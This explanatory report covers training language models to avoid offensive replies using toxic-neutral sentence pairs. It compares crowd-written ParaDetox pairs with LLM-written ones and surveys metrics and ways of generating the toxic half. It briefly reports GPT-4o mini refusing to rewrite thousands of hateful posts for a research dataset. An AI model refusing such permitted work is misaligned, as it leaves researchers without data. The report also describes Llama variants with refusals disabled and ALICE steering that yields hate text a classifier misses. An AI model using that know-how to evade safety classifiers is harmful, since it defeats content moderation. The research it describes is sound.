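# Training language models to avoid offensive replies with machine-written pairs of toxic and neutral sentences

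## What are toxic-neutral pairs, and why train on them?

A toxic-neutral pair is two texts, one offensive and one inoffensive, that either share a meaning or answer the same prompt. Researchers collect thousands of these pairs and use them to train language models to avoid offensive replies. Crowd workers wrote the neutral texts in ParaDetox, the first large English collection. In more recent projects, a language model writes the neutral text, and sometimes both.

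In this report, "toxic" and "offensive" both mean rude, insulting or hateful enough to offend. In experiments, researchers use "toxic" more narrowly to mean flagged by their chosen classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. A common choice is Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave the discussion.

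### Where the insults come from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a specific purpose.

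In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied a typical case, a chatbot trained first on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then fine-tuned on small sets of conversations in which crowd workers displayed empathy, personality or knowledge. Fine-tuning made the chatbot politer, though that wasn't the aim. On ordinary small talk, a classifier flagged 8.1% of its replies before fine-tuning and 1.8% after. The benefit vanished when people tried to provoke the chatbot. Judges accepted 55% of its replies, compared with 57% for the version trained only on Reddit.

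Language models learn to produce offensive text in pre-training. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to five language models of the time, and scored the toxicity of what the models wrote next. In 25 tries per prompt, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless prompts and 87% of the toxic ones. The web text used to train its predecessor, GPT-2, contained a good deal of offensive material, and a simple experiment showed that training data affects toxicity. Further training on non-toxic web documents cut GPT-2's rate on harmless prompts from 48% to 23%, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%.

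Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version, which had only been pre-trained, had a toxicity probability of 20.3% on non-toxic prompts and 98.8% on toxic ones. For the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 2.6% and 62.8%. (The paper describes these percentages as average scores, but on toxic prompts they exceed the maximum scores it reports, so they are probably frequencies.) General fine-tuning therefore prevents most unprovoked insults, but it is much less effective against insults in reply to an insult, because the models tend to mirror the tone of the prompt.

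### Two kinds of pair, two kinds of model

In a same-meaning pair, the neutral text paraphrases the toxic one. For example, ParaDetox pairs "so why would anyone believe this moron?" with "so why would anyone believe this person?", which removes the insult but keeps the doubt about the person.

In a same-prompt pair, the two texts are alternative replies to the same message and don't have to share any content. In one training example from Xu and colleagues, someone says they hate everyone and asks whether that is acceptable. The original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The researchers replaced it with an offer to change the subject and talk about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops.

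These kinds of pairs can overlap. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had chatbots rewrite their own toxic continuations with the prompt still in context, so both texts answer the same prompt and say much the same thing.

The models trained on these pairs differ more than the pairs themselves do. A rewriter takes someone else's toxic sentence and returns a neutral one, which must keep the original meaning. A newspaper might use one to suggest milder wording to a reader about to post a comment. A detoxified chatbot writes its own reply to any prompt. The reply should not offend, but it can say something quite different from the insult the chatbot would otherwise have produced.

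The same pair can be used to train either a rewriter or a chatbot. To train a rewriter, developers use the toxic half as the input and the neutral half as the correct answer. To train a chatbot, they label the neutral half as preferred and the toxic half as rejected, usually for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned chatbots on ParaDetox, a dataset collected for training rewriters.

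Results from rewriting do not transfer easily to chatbots. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats rewriting and toxic generation as separate tasks, each with its own datasets and measures. Most comparisons between machine-written and human-written pairs evaluate rewriters, and a good rewriter is only indirect evidence that the same pairs would make a chatbot polite.

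### Why deletion was not enough

One way to make a model less toxic is to delete toxic text from its training data. Xu and colleagues removed every example from their Reddit data in which a safety classifier flagged either the message or the reply, then trained a smaller chatbot on the remaining 70%. The share of its replies that a classifier flagged fell from 15.9% to 5.8%.

That is a real gain, but training data with no abuse in it also has no sensible responses to abuse. Chatbots of this type often copied words from the message they were answering, so a model trained on such data may repeat the abuse. Developers removed offensive forums from the training data of DialoGPT, another chatbot in the comparison, but when a user remarked that old people were gross, it replied, "They are gross." When it was deliberately provoked, judges accepted between 53% and 62% of its replies, depending on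 a setting for their minimum length, about the same as for the unfiltered Reddit model. Similarly, in experiments by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 still produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of toxic prompts, even after extra training on clean text.

Xu and colleagues proposed instead keeping the abusive message and replacing the reply, so that the model trains on the abuse together with an example of how to respond. They gave this model and the filtered model the same conversational fine-tuning, but mixed in more replaced replies for the model already trained on them. The classifier flagged 0.2% of that model's replies, compared with 6.8% of the filtered model's. Without the additional replaced replies during fine-tuning, the effect wore off and the classifier flagged 13.2% of the model's replies.

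The 0.2% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since every replacement was a stock change of subject. A larger chatbot with the same kind of training changed the subject in two thirds of its replies to Reddit messages. When people tried to provoke it, judges accepted 75.6% of its replies, which is better than 55% but far from all. In principle, a pair of sentences written for the same prompt can teach more, because the neutral sentence can be an actual answer and the toxic one, which Xu and colleagues threw away, stays in the training as an example of what to avoid.

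A more recent experiment suggests that deleting toxic text from the training data can make it harder to reduce a model's toxicity later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pre-trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Straight after pre-training, the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the model with none, but after DPO on general preference data it was less toxic. It then scored 13.0 out of 100 for toxicity on the RealToxicityPrompts test, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it scored 27.5, compared with 38.9.

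The proposed explanation is that a model trained on a lot of abusive text forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later training can suppress more easily. In support, simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data. The finding is narrow, though. The models are tiny by current standards, the advantage had begun to shrink when 4chan made up 20% of the data, and there was almost no advantage with plain supervised fine-tuning (37.6 against 39.3 on ToxiGen).

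Toxic text in a training corpus can also be rewritten instead of kept or deleted. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model finds toxic passages and rewrites them without changing their meaning. Training on the rewritten corpus cut the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, an old and mid-sized model, from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting effectively produces a toxic-neutral pair for each passage, but GPT2-XL learns only from the neutral half.

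### How crowd workers made ParaDetox

Most comparisons with human-written data use a single dataset, *ParaDetox*. To build it, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and a collection of online comments published by Google's Jigsaw unit. They kept the sentences to between 5 and 20 tokens and put them through three tasks on a crowdsourcing platform.

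1. Three workers received each sentence and had to rewrite it so that it no longer sounded offensive but still meant the same. A worker could also declare the sentence impossible to rewrite and give a reason.
2. Workers saw the original next to the rewrite and answered whether the two meant the same.
3. Workers saw the rewrite on its own and answered whether it contained insults or swear words.

Three to five people judged each item in the two checks. The researchers combined their answers with a method that gives more weight to workers who usually agree with the others, and they discarded any verdict with 90% confidence or less. Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for marking a sentence as impossible to rewrite only if another worker agreed. They needed that second option because in a sentence like "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" the insult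 is the message, and a polite version would say something else.

Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 received at least one accepted rewrite, and there were 20,437 rewrites in all. The dataset cost $811.55, or about seven cents per sentence. The workers edited lightly, making 1.36 changes per sentence on average. In the Reddit and Twitter material, more than a fifth of the changes removed or replaced a common swear word. Some workers went too far and replaced harmless words such as "dead" with euphemisms.

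Crowd workers cost seven cents a sentence, so money is a weak reason to replace them, at least in English and at this scale. Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko (2024) had language models do the rewriting instead. In *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?*, they also mention the uneven skill of crowd workers and the biases that come with their backgrounds. Chatbots give a further reason, because ParaDetox consists of isolated sentences without the messages they answered and so contains no same-prompt pairs.

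### Scores for rewriters

Three automatic scores, each from 0 to 1, measure how well a rewriter works. The versions below come from Logacheva and colleagues.

- STA (style transfer accuracy) stands for non-toxicity. It is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier passes as clean.
- SIM stands for preserved meaning. A model turns the original and the rewrite into two lists of numbers, and SIM measures how nearly the lists point in the same direction.
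- FL stands for fluency. It is the share of rewrites that a classifier for grammatical acceptability approves.

A joint score, J, multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the products. For n original sentences x and their rewrites y:

J = (1/n) × Σ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ)

Suppose the rewrite "so why would anyone believe this person?" gets 0.9 for non-toxicity (STA), 0.8 for meaning (SIM) and 0.9 for fluency (FL). Its contribution to the overall score, J, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. Because the scores are multiplied, one very low score makes the product low even when the others are high. A program that returns every toxic sentence unchanged has a perfect SIM of 1.0 and an FL of 0.91, but its STA is 0.02, so its J is also 0.02.

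J is a rough guide even within one paper. Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a small language model suited to rewriting, on ParaDetox. It scored a J of 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 for the human rewrites in the test set. Human raters found 76% of BART's rewrites good on all three counts, but only 21% of those from a program that deletes swear words, although that program's automatic J was a respectable 0.46. Across the systems they rated, automatic and human J hardly correlated.

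J scores from different papers aren't comparable, because the papers calculate them differently. Like the original paper, Moskovskiy and colleagues fine-tuned BART on ParaDetox and tested it on 671 held-out sentences, but they report a J of 0.444. Most of the gap comes from SIM, which was 0.86 in the original paper but 0.62 in theirs because they used BLEURT, a stricter measure of similarity. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) worked in several languages and changed the toxicity classifier, the similarity model and the base model. They also replaced the fluency classifier with ChrF1, which measures character overlap with a human-written rewrite, so a good rewrite in different words loses points.

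It is sometimes unclear which formula produced a J score. Zhang and colleagues define J as the cube root of the product, but for their own pairs they report 0.773, which is the plain product of 0.785, 1.000 and 0.985. The cube root would be 0.92. J scores are comparable only between systems that the same researchers scored with the same tools.

### Scores for chatbots

A chatbot's reply has no original sentence to stay close to, so SIM is of little use. The main measure is the toxic ratio, the share of a model's replies that a classifier scores as toxic. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as toxic when Perspective API scores it above 50%. The instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B had a toxic ratio of 39.5% on 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which they chose as a stress test. The ratio would be far lower on everyday prompts.

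The toxic ratio is easy to confuse with the older measure from RealToxicityPrompts, which records whether at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The two can differ greatly. If each continuation independently had just under a 3% chance of being toxic, about half of all prompts would produce at least one toxic text in 25 continuations.

The classifier matters as much as the prompts. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 80%. They warn that such tools overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority. Google can also change Perspective API between versions, as *TriEval* (2026) points out, so toxic ratios from different years may not be comparable.

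Since a chatbot could avoid all offence by writing nonsense, researchers usually report perplexity as well. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model, and a lower value means that the text looks more likely to it. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Xu and colleagues measure it on human conversations to check whether a chatbot can still predict what people say once it has had safety training. Zhang, Jiang and Zou use it to judge the quality of the chatbot's own output. Values are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, and a low value doesn't prove that a reply is good, because overused stock phrases are also easy to predict.

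## Can a language model write the neutral half as well as people do?

Writing the neutral half of a pair is easier than writing the toxic half, because the language model only has to reword an insult that someone has already posted on Reddit or Twitter. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a model given a few examples of good rewrites in its prompt can do this about as well as crowd workers, and sometimes better. Machine-written neutral sentences are usually cleaner than human ones, but they tend to drift further from the original meaning.

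Researchers mostly compare human-written and machine-written pairs indirectly. They train one copy of a small rewriting model on each, then score both copies' rewrites of new toxic sentences. This tests how useful the pairs are for training, which isn't quite the same as how well they are written, since a small model may learn more from consistent rewrites than from subtle ones.

### Why examples matter

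In zero-shot prompting, the generator receives instructions and a toxic sentence but no sample answers. Moskovskiy and colleagues created the PseudoParaDetox dataset in 2024 using a prompt with instructions to make the text non-toxic, keep as much of the meaning as possible, add nothing and explain nothing. A few-shot prompt also includes several toxic sentences with their neutral versions, so a ten-shot prompt has ten such pairs. These examples influence only the answer to that prompt and don't change the model's parameters.

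Examples help because the instructions don't specify how much to change. A generator can follow them by replacing one swear word or by rephrasing the whole sentence. Crowd workers usually changed a word or two, and a few of their rewrites show this better than a description would.

Moskovskiy and colleagues tested how examples affected variants of Meta's Llama 3 with refusals disabled. For the 70-billion-parameter version, ten examples raised the automatic score for preserved meaning (SIM) from 0.478 to 0.566. Non-toxicity (STA) fell only from 0.995 to 0.971, so the joint score (J) rose from 0.456 to 0.499. Ten more examples brought almost no further improvement.

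The 8-billion-parameter (8B) version did best with five examples. With twenty, its J was 0.429, slightly worse than with none, because STA fell from 0.975 to 0.807. The researchers suspect that some examples led the models to change only the most toxic part of a sentence and leave milder rudeness alone.

The examples in the prompt usually come from people. For the multilingual dataset SynthDetoxM (2025), Moskovskiy and colleagues ranked existing human-written pairs by how much toxicity the rewrite removed and how well it kept the meaning, then used the best ten in each language as examples. They had no human-written pairs in French, so they asked annotators to write ten.

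### Llama 3 in place of the crowd

PseudoParaDetox used the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 to rewrite the 19,744 toxic sentences in ParaDetox's training set. These models are long out of date, but this is still one of the few experiments in which people rated the results. Refusals were rare. The 8B model declined 94 sentences when given no examples and 22 when given ten, and the 70B model declined 27 and 18 respectively.

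Moskovskiy and colleagues then trained BART, the small rewriting model from the ParaDetox experiments, on each version of the data with the same settings. Three graduates rated BART's rewrites of held-out sentences. The table gives the graduates' scores for the unmodified generators.

| Who wrote the neutral half | Non-toxicity (STA) | Meaning (SIM) | Fluency (FL) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.661 |
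| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.970 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3 8B, ten examples | 0.930 | 0.810 | 0.835 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 0.975 | 0.730 | 0.788 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3 70B, ten examples | 0.955 | 0.860 | 0.893 | 0.733 |

Without examples, both generators produced worse training data than crowd workers. Rewriters trained on that data removed more toxicity but lost much more of the meaning. With ten examples, the 70B model nearly matched the crowd workers on meaning and did better on the other two scores.

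The low scores probably reflect a real loss of meaning, because raters were told to accept a complete change of wording as long as the core meaning survived. In one example from the instructions, "I sincerely pray that does not occur" counts as having the same meaning as a profane sentence expressing the same hope.

The ten-shot data's lead over the crowd's is less certain. The three raters' scores correlated at between 0.63 and 0.72, which is decent but not close agreement. The ratings may also be noisy. When the researchers disabled the 8B model's refusals and used no examples, the automatic scores hardly changed (SIM went from 0.471 to 0.472), but human-rated SIM rose from 0.600 to 0.720 and J from 0.437 to 0.557. If two rewriters with nearly identical automatic scores can differ by 0.12 in human-rated J, a lead of 0.07 isn't much. On the other hand, the 70B variant with refusals disabled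 and ten examples also beat the crowd's data, scoring 0.762.

The automatic scores alone would not have shown most of this. J was 0.444 for the crowd's data, 0.445 for the 70B model's data without examples and 0.462 with ten examples. By that measure, the zero-shot data was as good as the human data, but the raters scored it 0.10 lower.

### Is GPT-4o mini "comparable" to the crowd?

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, replaced the crowd workers at every stage with GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It rewrote the toxic sentences from ParaDetox without being shown examples, then checked its own rewrites by answering the same two questions the crowd workers had. This produced 19,726 pairs, named ParaDetox-LLM. The researchers trained one copy of BART-large, a bigger version of BART, on 80% of these pairs and another on 80% of the human-written ones.

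The copy trained on machine-written pairs scored higher than the copy trained on crowdsourced pairs for non-toxicity (0.98 against 0.96) and fluency (0.91 against 0.71), but lower for preserved meaning (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues call the two datasets comparable and conclude that language models can match the quality of human annotation.

"Comparable" is fair for non-toxicity, where both versions score close to the maximum, but hard to defend for meaning. The machine-written data scores 0.15 lower on meaning, a large loss on the measure that separates a rewrite of the original from just a polite sentence. A joint score would hide this loss, since multiplying the three averages gives about 0.62 for the machine-written data and 0.58 for the crowd's. The machine-written data comes out ahead because its gain in fluency outweighs its loss in meaning.

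That gain is doubtful, because the score of 0.71 for human-written data is unusually low. In the original ParaDetox experiments, Logacheva and colleagues reported 0.89 for BART trained on the same crowd-written sentences, also using a classifier of grammatical acceptability. Moskovskiy and colleagues reported 0.82. Yuan and colleagues used different test sentences, so their figure needn't match theirs exactly, but a score of 0.82 or 0.89 for the human-written data would have made the gain much smaller.

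The design also weakens the comparison, because each copy of BART-large was tested on sentences from its own dataset instead of a shared set. A further score, BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a rewrite shares with a reference answer, was 0.65 for the copy trained on machine-written data and 0.71 for the copy trained on crowd-written data. But each copy's reference answers came from the same source as its training data, so these scores measure how well the copy imitated its source, not which source was better. The comparison relies on automatic scores and includes no human ratings.

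### German, Russian and Spanish

Human-written pairs are much scarcer outside English. MultiParaDetox, the main collection, has 1,000 pairs per language, and only 400 of them were public when Moskovskiy and colleagues built SynthDetoxM. They had nine open-weight models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, rewrite toxic comments with ten examples in the prompt, and kept the rewrites that best combined non-toxicity with similarity to the original. This produced 4,000 pairs each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. MultiParaDetox has no French pairs, so the comparison with human-written data covers only the other three languages.

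The rewriter was mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it separately on the 400 human-written pairs per language, on 400 synthetic pairs per language, on the full synthetic set, and on the full synthetic set followed by the human pairs. To compare human and synthetic data at 400 pairs per language, they trained ten models on different portions of the synthetic data and averaged their scores.

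| Language | Training pairs | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 400 human | 0.722 | 0.848 | 0.602 | 0.383 |
| German | 400 synthetic | 0.681 | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.463 |
| German | all synthetic | 0.728 | 0.899 | 0.734 | 0.484 |
| German | all synthetic, then human | 0.615 | 0.954 | 0.821 | 0.483 |
| Russian | 400 human | 0.748 | 0.852 | 0.643 | 0.434 |
| Russian | 400 synthetic | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.656 | 0.478 |
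| Russian | all synthetic | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.521 |
| Russian | all synthetic, then human | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| Spanish | 400 human | 0.597 | 0.880 | 0.616 | 0.335 |
| Spanish | 400 synthetic | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.611 | 0.416 |
| Spanish | all synthetic | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.621 | 0.471 |
| Spanish | all synthetic, then human | 0.681 | 0.907 | 0.653 | 0.413 |

(The paper's prose partly contradicts these figures. For example, it credits the human pairs alone with the highest German SIM, 0.954, which in the table belongs to the two-stage training.)

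At equal size, the synthetic pairs gave a higher J than the human pairs in all three languages, but the advantage looks secure only in Spanish. In German, the ten models' STA varied by ±0.213 and their J by ±0.117, which is more than the difference in J from the human pairs. In Russian and Spanish, J varied by only ±0.014 and ±0.023. However, another table in the paper gives different J scores for what appear to be the same models. There, the synthetic pairs lead by 0.402 to 0.344 in Spanish, but only by 0.460 to 0.446 in German and 0.475 to 0.472 in Russian.

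The full synthetic set clearly outperforms the human set in all three languages in both tables. It is ten times as large, so this doesn't mean its individual pairs are better. But a large supply of pairs is much of the reason for using a generator.

### Why human data helped in Russian and hurt in Spanish

Finishing training on the human pairs lowered J from 0.471 to 0.413 in Spanish but raised it from 0.521 to 0.540 in Russian. In both languages, non-toxicity fell while SIM and FL rose. J is the product of these three scores, so its direction depended on whether the loss in non-toxicity was proportionally larger than the combined gains in SIM and FL.

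In Spanish, STA dropped by 21% while SIM and FL each rose by about 5%, so the product of the three fell. In Russian, STA dropped by only 12% while SIM rose by 6% and FL by 11%, so the product rose slightly. In German, the changes cancelled out almost exactly.

A likely explanation is that the human annotators edited lightly, as they did in English. A rewriter that imitates them keeps more of the original sentence, including more of the words that a toxicity classifier flags.

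The Russian improvement depends entirely on FL, which in this experiment is ChrF1, a measure of character overlap with a reference rewrite. The reference rewrites came from MultiParaDetox, as did the human training pairs, so training on those pairs helped mT0-XL match the references. The product of STA and SIM alone fell in every language, including Russian (from 0.778 to 0.721).

Character overlap is also a poor measure of fluency. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with native speakers' judgments of the output of 20 rewriting systems in nine languages. In five of the languages, including German and English, overlap scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency.

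Moskovskiy and colleagues suggest another explanation for the weak results of the human pairs, which is that human rewrites may be too complex or nuanced for a relatively small model to learn from. That is possible, but they didn't test it, and low STA from light editing would produce much the same scores.

### Cleaner, sometimes smoother, and further from the original

Greater cleanliness is the most consistent advantage of machine-written data. It appears in the human ratings for PseudoParaDetox, in the ParaDetox-LLM scores, and in the Russian and Spanish results. German is the exception when the datasets are the same size, but those results were very unstable.

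It is less certain that the machine-written data is more fluent. Grammar classifiers scored it higher than the crowd-written data in English, but human raters found three of the four rewriters trained on zero-shot data less fluent than the one trained on crowd-written data. Only the 70B model with ten examples clearly improved on the crowd-written data.

Loss of meaning is the main weakness, at least in English. All the PseudoParaDetox variants that people rated preserved less meaning than the crowd's rewrites, as did ParaDetox-LLM. Good prompting reduces the loss. In SynthDetoxM, where the generators saw ten examples and the researchers then selected for similarity, the equal-sized synthetic set scored 0.02 lower on preserved meaning in Spanish, about the same in Russian, and higher in German.

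One cause is that language models rewrite more freely than crowd workers, who tended to edit as little as they could. Moskovskiy and colleagues suppose that the models add text and so move away from the original. Another cause is that a model may produce something polite when no faithful rewrite exists. Yuan and colleagues illustrate their prompts with the insult "Don't you have a brain?", rewritten as "Could you please consider a different perspective?" The ParaDetox workers could have marked such an insult as impossible to rewrite. GPT-4o mini's rewriting prompt did not include that option, although the model's later check might have discarded the result.

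ParaDeHate, a set of rewritten hate speech from the same researchers, contains similar cases. One tweet complains about people who always agree and asks them to "fight me or something". The rewrite, which wishes they would "share their own opinions or challenge my thoughts", keeps the complaint but loses the joke and the temper. In another tweet, a demand that somebody choke a noisy spectator becomes a request to stop that person. Whether this counts as lost meaning depends on the purpose. A moderator would want the violence removed, while a tool that suggests milder wording to the tweet's author should probably keep the exasperation.

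Newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models on rewriting toxic sentences in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Human rewrites of the 600 test sentences had a SIM of 0.936 and a J of 0.825. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.830 and 0.636, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.770 and 0.562, and GPT-5 Chat scored 0.734 and 0.539. These scores are for the models' own rewrites, not for a rewriter trained on them. Tatar is also a hard test, because the models' training data will have contained far less of it than of English.

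The scoring explains part of the gap. FL in the Tatar test measures closeness to human reference answers, which favours people, and SIM falls whenever a rewrite departs from the original wording, even if it keeps the meaning. A program that only deletes listed Tatar swear words reached a J of 0.579, ahead of both Claude and GPT-5. Human raters rated a similar program poorly in the ParaDetox experiments, so the Tatar figures do not establish that GPT-5 rewrites worse than a word list.

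People who build datasets have nonetheless noticed the drift in practice. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe how teams prepared data in six new languages for a competition. The French team tried language models, found biases in their rewrites and had a linguist write all 600 by hand. The Hebrew team had people correct rewrites drafted by a language model. These annotators had to check for remaining toxic words, but most of the errors they watched for involved lost or altered meaning: sentences that were too soft, left out important content, added new information or used an imprecise synonym.

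### When another model is the judge

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a language model to judge which of two rewrites is better. In the SynthDetoxM comparison, GPT-4o chose the rewriter trained on the full synthetic set in 59% of cases and the one trained on human pairs in 19%. The rest were ties. With training sets of equal size, the rewriter trained on synthetic data still won 58% of cases. Moskovskiy and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because model judges can be biased by position. They had no human raters to confirm the results.

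Human raters and GPT-4o broadly agreed in their judgments of PseudoParaDetox. Moskovskiy and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 sentences with rewrites from two versions of BART, one trained on crowdsourced data and the other on data written by a Llama variant with refusals disabled. When the prompt for the 70B Llama variant included ten examples, GPT-4o preferred the rewrites from the BART trained on machine-written data in 65% of comparisons. With no examples, that fell to 39%. Human raters also preferred the ten-example data to the crowdsourced data, and the crowdsourced data to the data generated without examples.

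GPT-4o sometimes changed its decision when the researchers repeated a comparison. Its preferences also looked different when it judged Llama's own rewrites instead of those from a BART model trained on them. Against BART trained on the crowd's data, Llama 3 70B won 88% of the time without examples and 79% with ten. GPT-4o therefore favoured Llama more strongly without examples, the condition that lost the most meaning in the training data. GPT-4o may give too little weight to changes in meaning when the text is well written, but there are no human ratings of those rewrites to check this.

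Researchers now commonly use language models to judge rewrites, even when people write them. The French team used Qwen 2.5 to check its linguist's 600 rewrites. The model rated 96% of them as not offensive, but only 10.8% as having exactly the same content. It found a slight change of tone in 61.6% and reduced emotional intensity in 24.3%. Neutral rewrites seem to lose some force whether a person or a model writes them.

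### Cost and exposure to abuse

Using a language model to write the neutral sentences is cheaper than paying crowd workers. Yuan and colleagues paid OpenAI $3.39 for ParaDeHate's 8,276 pairs, or about 0.04 cents per pair. Crowd workers for ParaDetox cost about four cents per accepted rewrite, roughly a hundred times as much. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

A rewriter may not need much data, however. Logacheva and colleagues found that BART trained on only 1,000 human-written pairs reached an automatic J of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the full dataset. At their prices, 1,000 pairs cost about $40. Using a language model instead of people matters more when a project needs hundreds of thousands of pairs or a language with few available workers. Dementieva and colleagues report that a single doctoral student wrote the Japanese rewrites for the 2025 competition. The student went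 through 3,488 sentences to obtain 600 pairs, mostly because the rest were so toxic that removing the toxicity would have left nothing.

Using a generator would also reduce how much abuse people have to read, which may be the better argument for it. In the ParaDetox project, workers read toxic sentences 63,000 times for the rewriting task alone, and the meaning check then showed originals to several more people. Workers earned two cents for a page of five rewrites. The ethics section of the ParaDetox paper considers whether someone could use the data in reverse to make polite text offensive, but it doesn't discuss how reading the abuse might affect the workers.

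When a language model writes the neutral sentences, nobody has to read an insult to rewrite it, but people still read some of the abuse. Moskovskiy and colleagues took their toxic comments from collections that human annotators had already labelled, and PseudoParaDetox recommends that people inspect machine-written pairs because some are repetitive or biased.

A language model can also spare human writers some of the worst material. Before the French linguist started work, Llama 3.1 70B filtered out sentences it classified as impossible to neutralise. It removed about half of the most toxic sentences and 22% of the milder ones from the Reddit part of the collection. However, the model may also discard sentences a person could have rewritten, and refusals can have the same effect. GPT-4o mini initially refused to rewrite 4,103 of the 11,905 hateful posts collected for ParaDeHate, and a second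 prompt recovered only 474 of them, leaving the rest without a neutral version.

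## How is the offensive half produced, and does it resemble human insults?

People and language models can write neutral halves only for insults already collected. Developers need to generate the toxic half when they start from neutral text, when they want two replies to the same prompt, or when they want a kind of abuse that is hard to find online. Researchers have obtained toxic text from language models in four ways: showing the model examples of hateful sentences, steering it with a classifier, having it rewrite neutral sentences offensively, and recording offensive text it writes without being told to.

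A single machine-written insult often passes for a human one, but datasets of machine-written insults are more repetitive than human abuse. Rewriters trained on these datasets have done worse than rewriters trained on human-written ones, though it is less clear that the repetition is the cause.

### Hate speech without swear words

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write the 274,186 statements in *ToxiGen*, which are about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half harmless. They wanted the toxic half to express veiled hate through stereotypes and slights, without swear words or slurs. Such text is hard to collect because researchers often find abusive posts by searching for keywords.

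For each group, the researchers collected one set of harmless sentences from blogs and news articles and one set of hateful sentences from Reddit and hate forums. They gave GPT-3 several sentences from one set, and it usually wrote more like them. They read the output, added the best sentences to the examples, and repeated the process many times. In the finished dataset, 98.2% of the statements contain no swear words or slurs, compared with 30% and 26% in two earlier collections of tweets.

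Annotators mostly took the statements for human writing. Three annotators judged each of 792 statements, and at least two of the three thought a person had written it in 90.5% of cases, or 92.9% for the toxic statements alone. But someone who sees one short sentence at a time can't tell whether a dataset is repetitive, so the result doesn't show much about how varied the statements are.

GPT-3 also didn't always write toxic statements when given hateful examples. In a smaller test, annotators rated 95.2% of the statements written from harmless examples as harmless, but only 67.7% of those written from hateful examples as toxic. ToxiGen labels each statement according to the examples it was written from, so many of its "toxic" statements probably don't seem toxic to readers.

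ToxiGen's toxic and harmless statements cover the same groups but aren't paired by meaning or prompt. Researchers who want pairs build them from these statements.

### Steering a model with a classifier

About 5% of ToxiGen came from a second method, called ALICE, which combines GPT-3 with a toxicity classifier while the text is still being written. For each possible next token, ALICE adds up how likely GPT-3 finds it and how strongly the classifier would then assign the text to a chosen class:

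score(token) = ½ × ln p(token | earlier text) + ½ × ln p(class | text including the token)

When the prompt contains hateful examples, ALICE favours wording that the classifier rates as harmless. GPT-3 tends to continue the hate, so the two together can produce hateful text that the classifier fails to flag. The classifier misclassified 26.4% of the results, compared with 16.8% of ordinary GPT-3 output. Often, though, ALICE made the text milder. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the average human rating of statements written from hateful examples fell from 3.75 to 2.97.

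Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, steered in the opposite direction to make same-prompt pairs. They gave sentences from Wikipedia to GPT-2, which wrote the neutral continuation by always choosing the most likely token. For the toxic continuation, they attached a classifier to GPT-2's internal activations. As GPT-2 wrote, a program calculated which small change to the activations would make the classifier more confident that the text was toxic, and applied it. The method aims for text that satisfies two conditions at once:

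p(text | toxic) ∝ p(text) × p(toxic | text)

The first factor keeps the continuation plausible as English and the second makes it offensive. Lee and colleagues produced 24,576 pairs this way, although training levelled off after about 6,000 of them.

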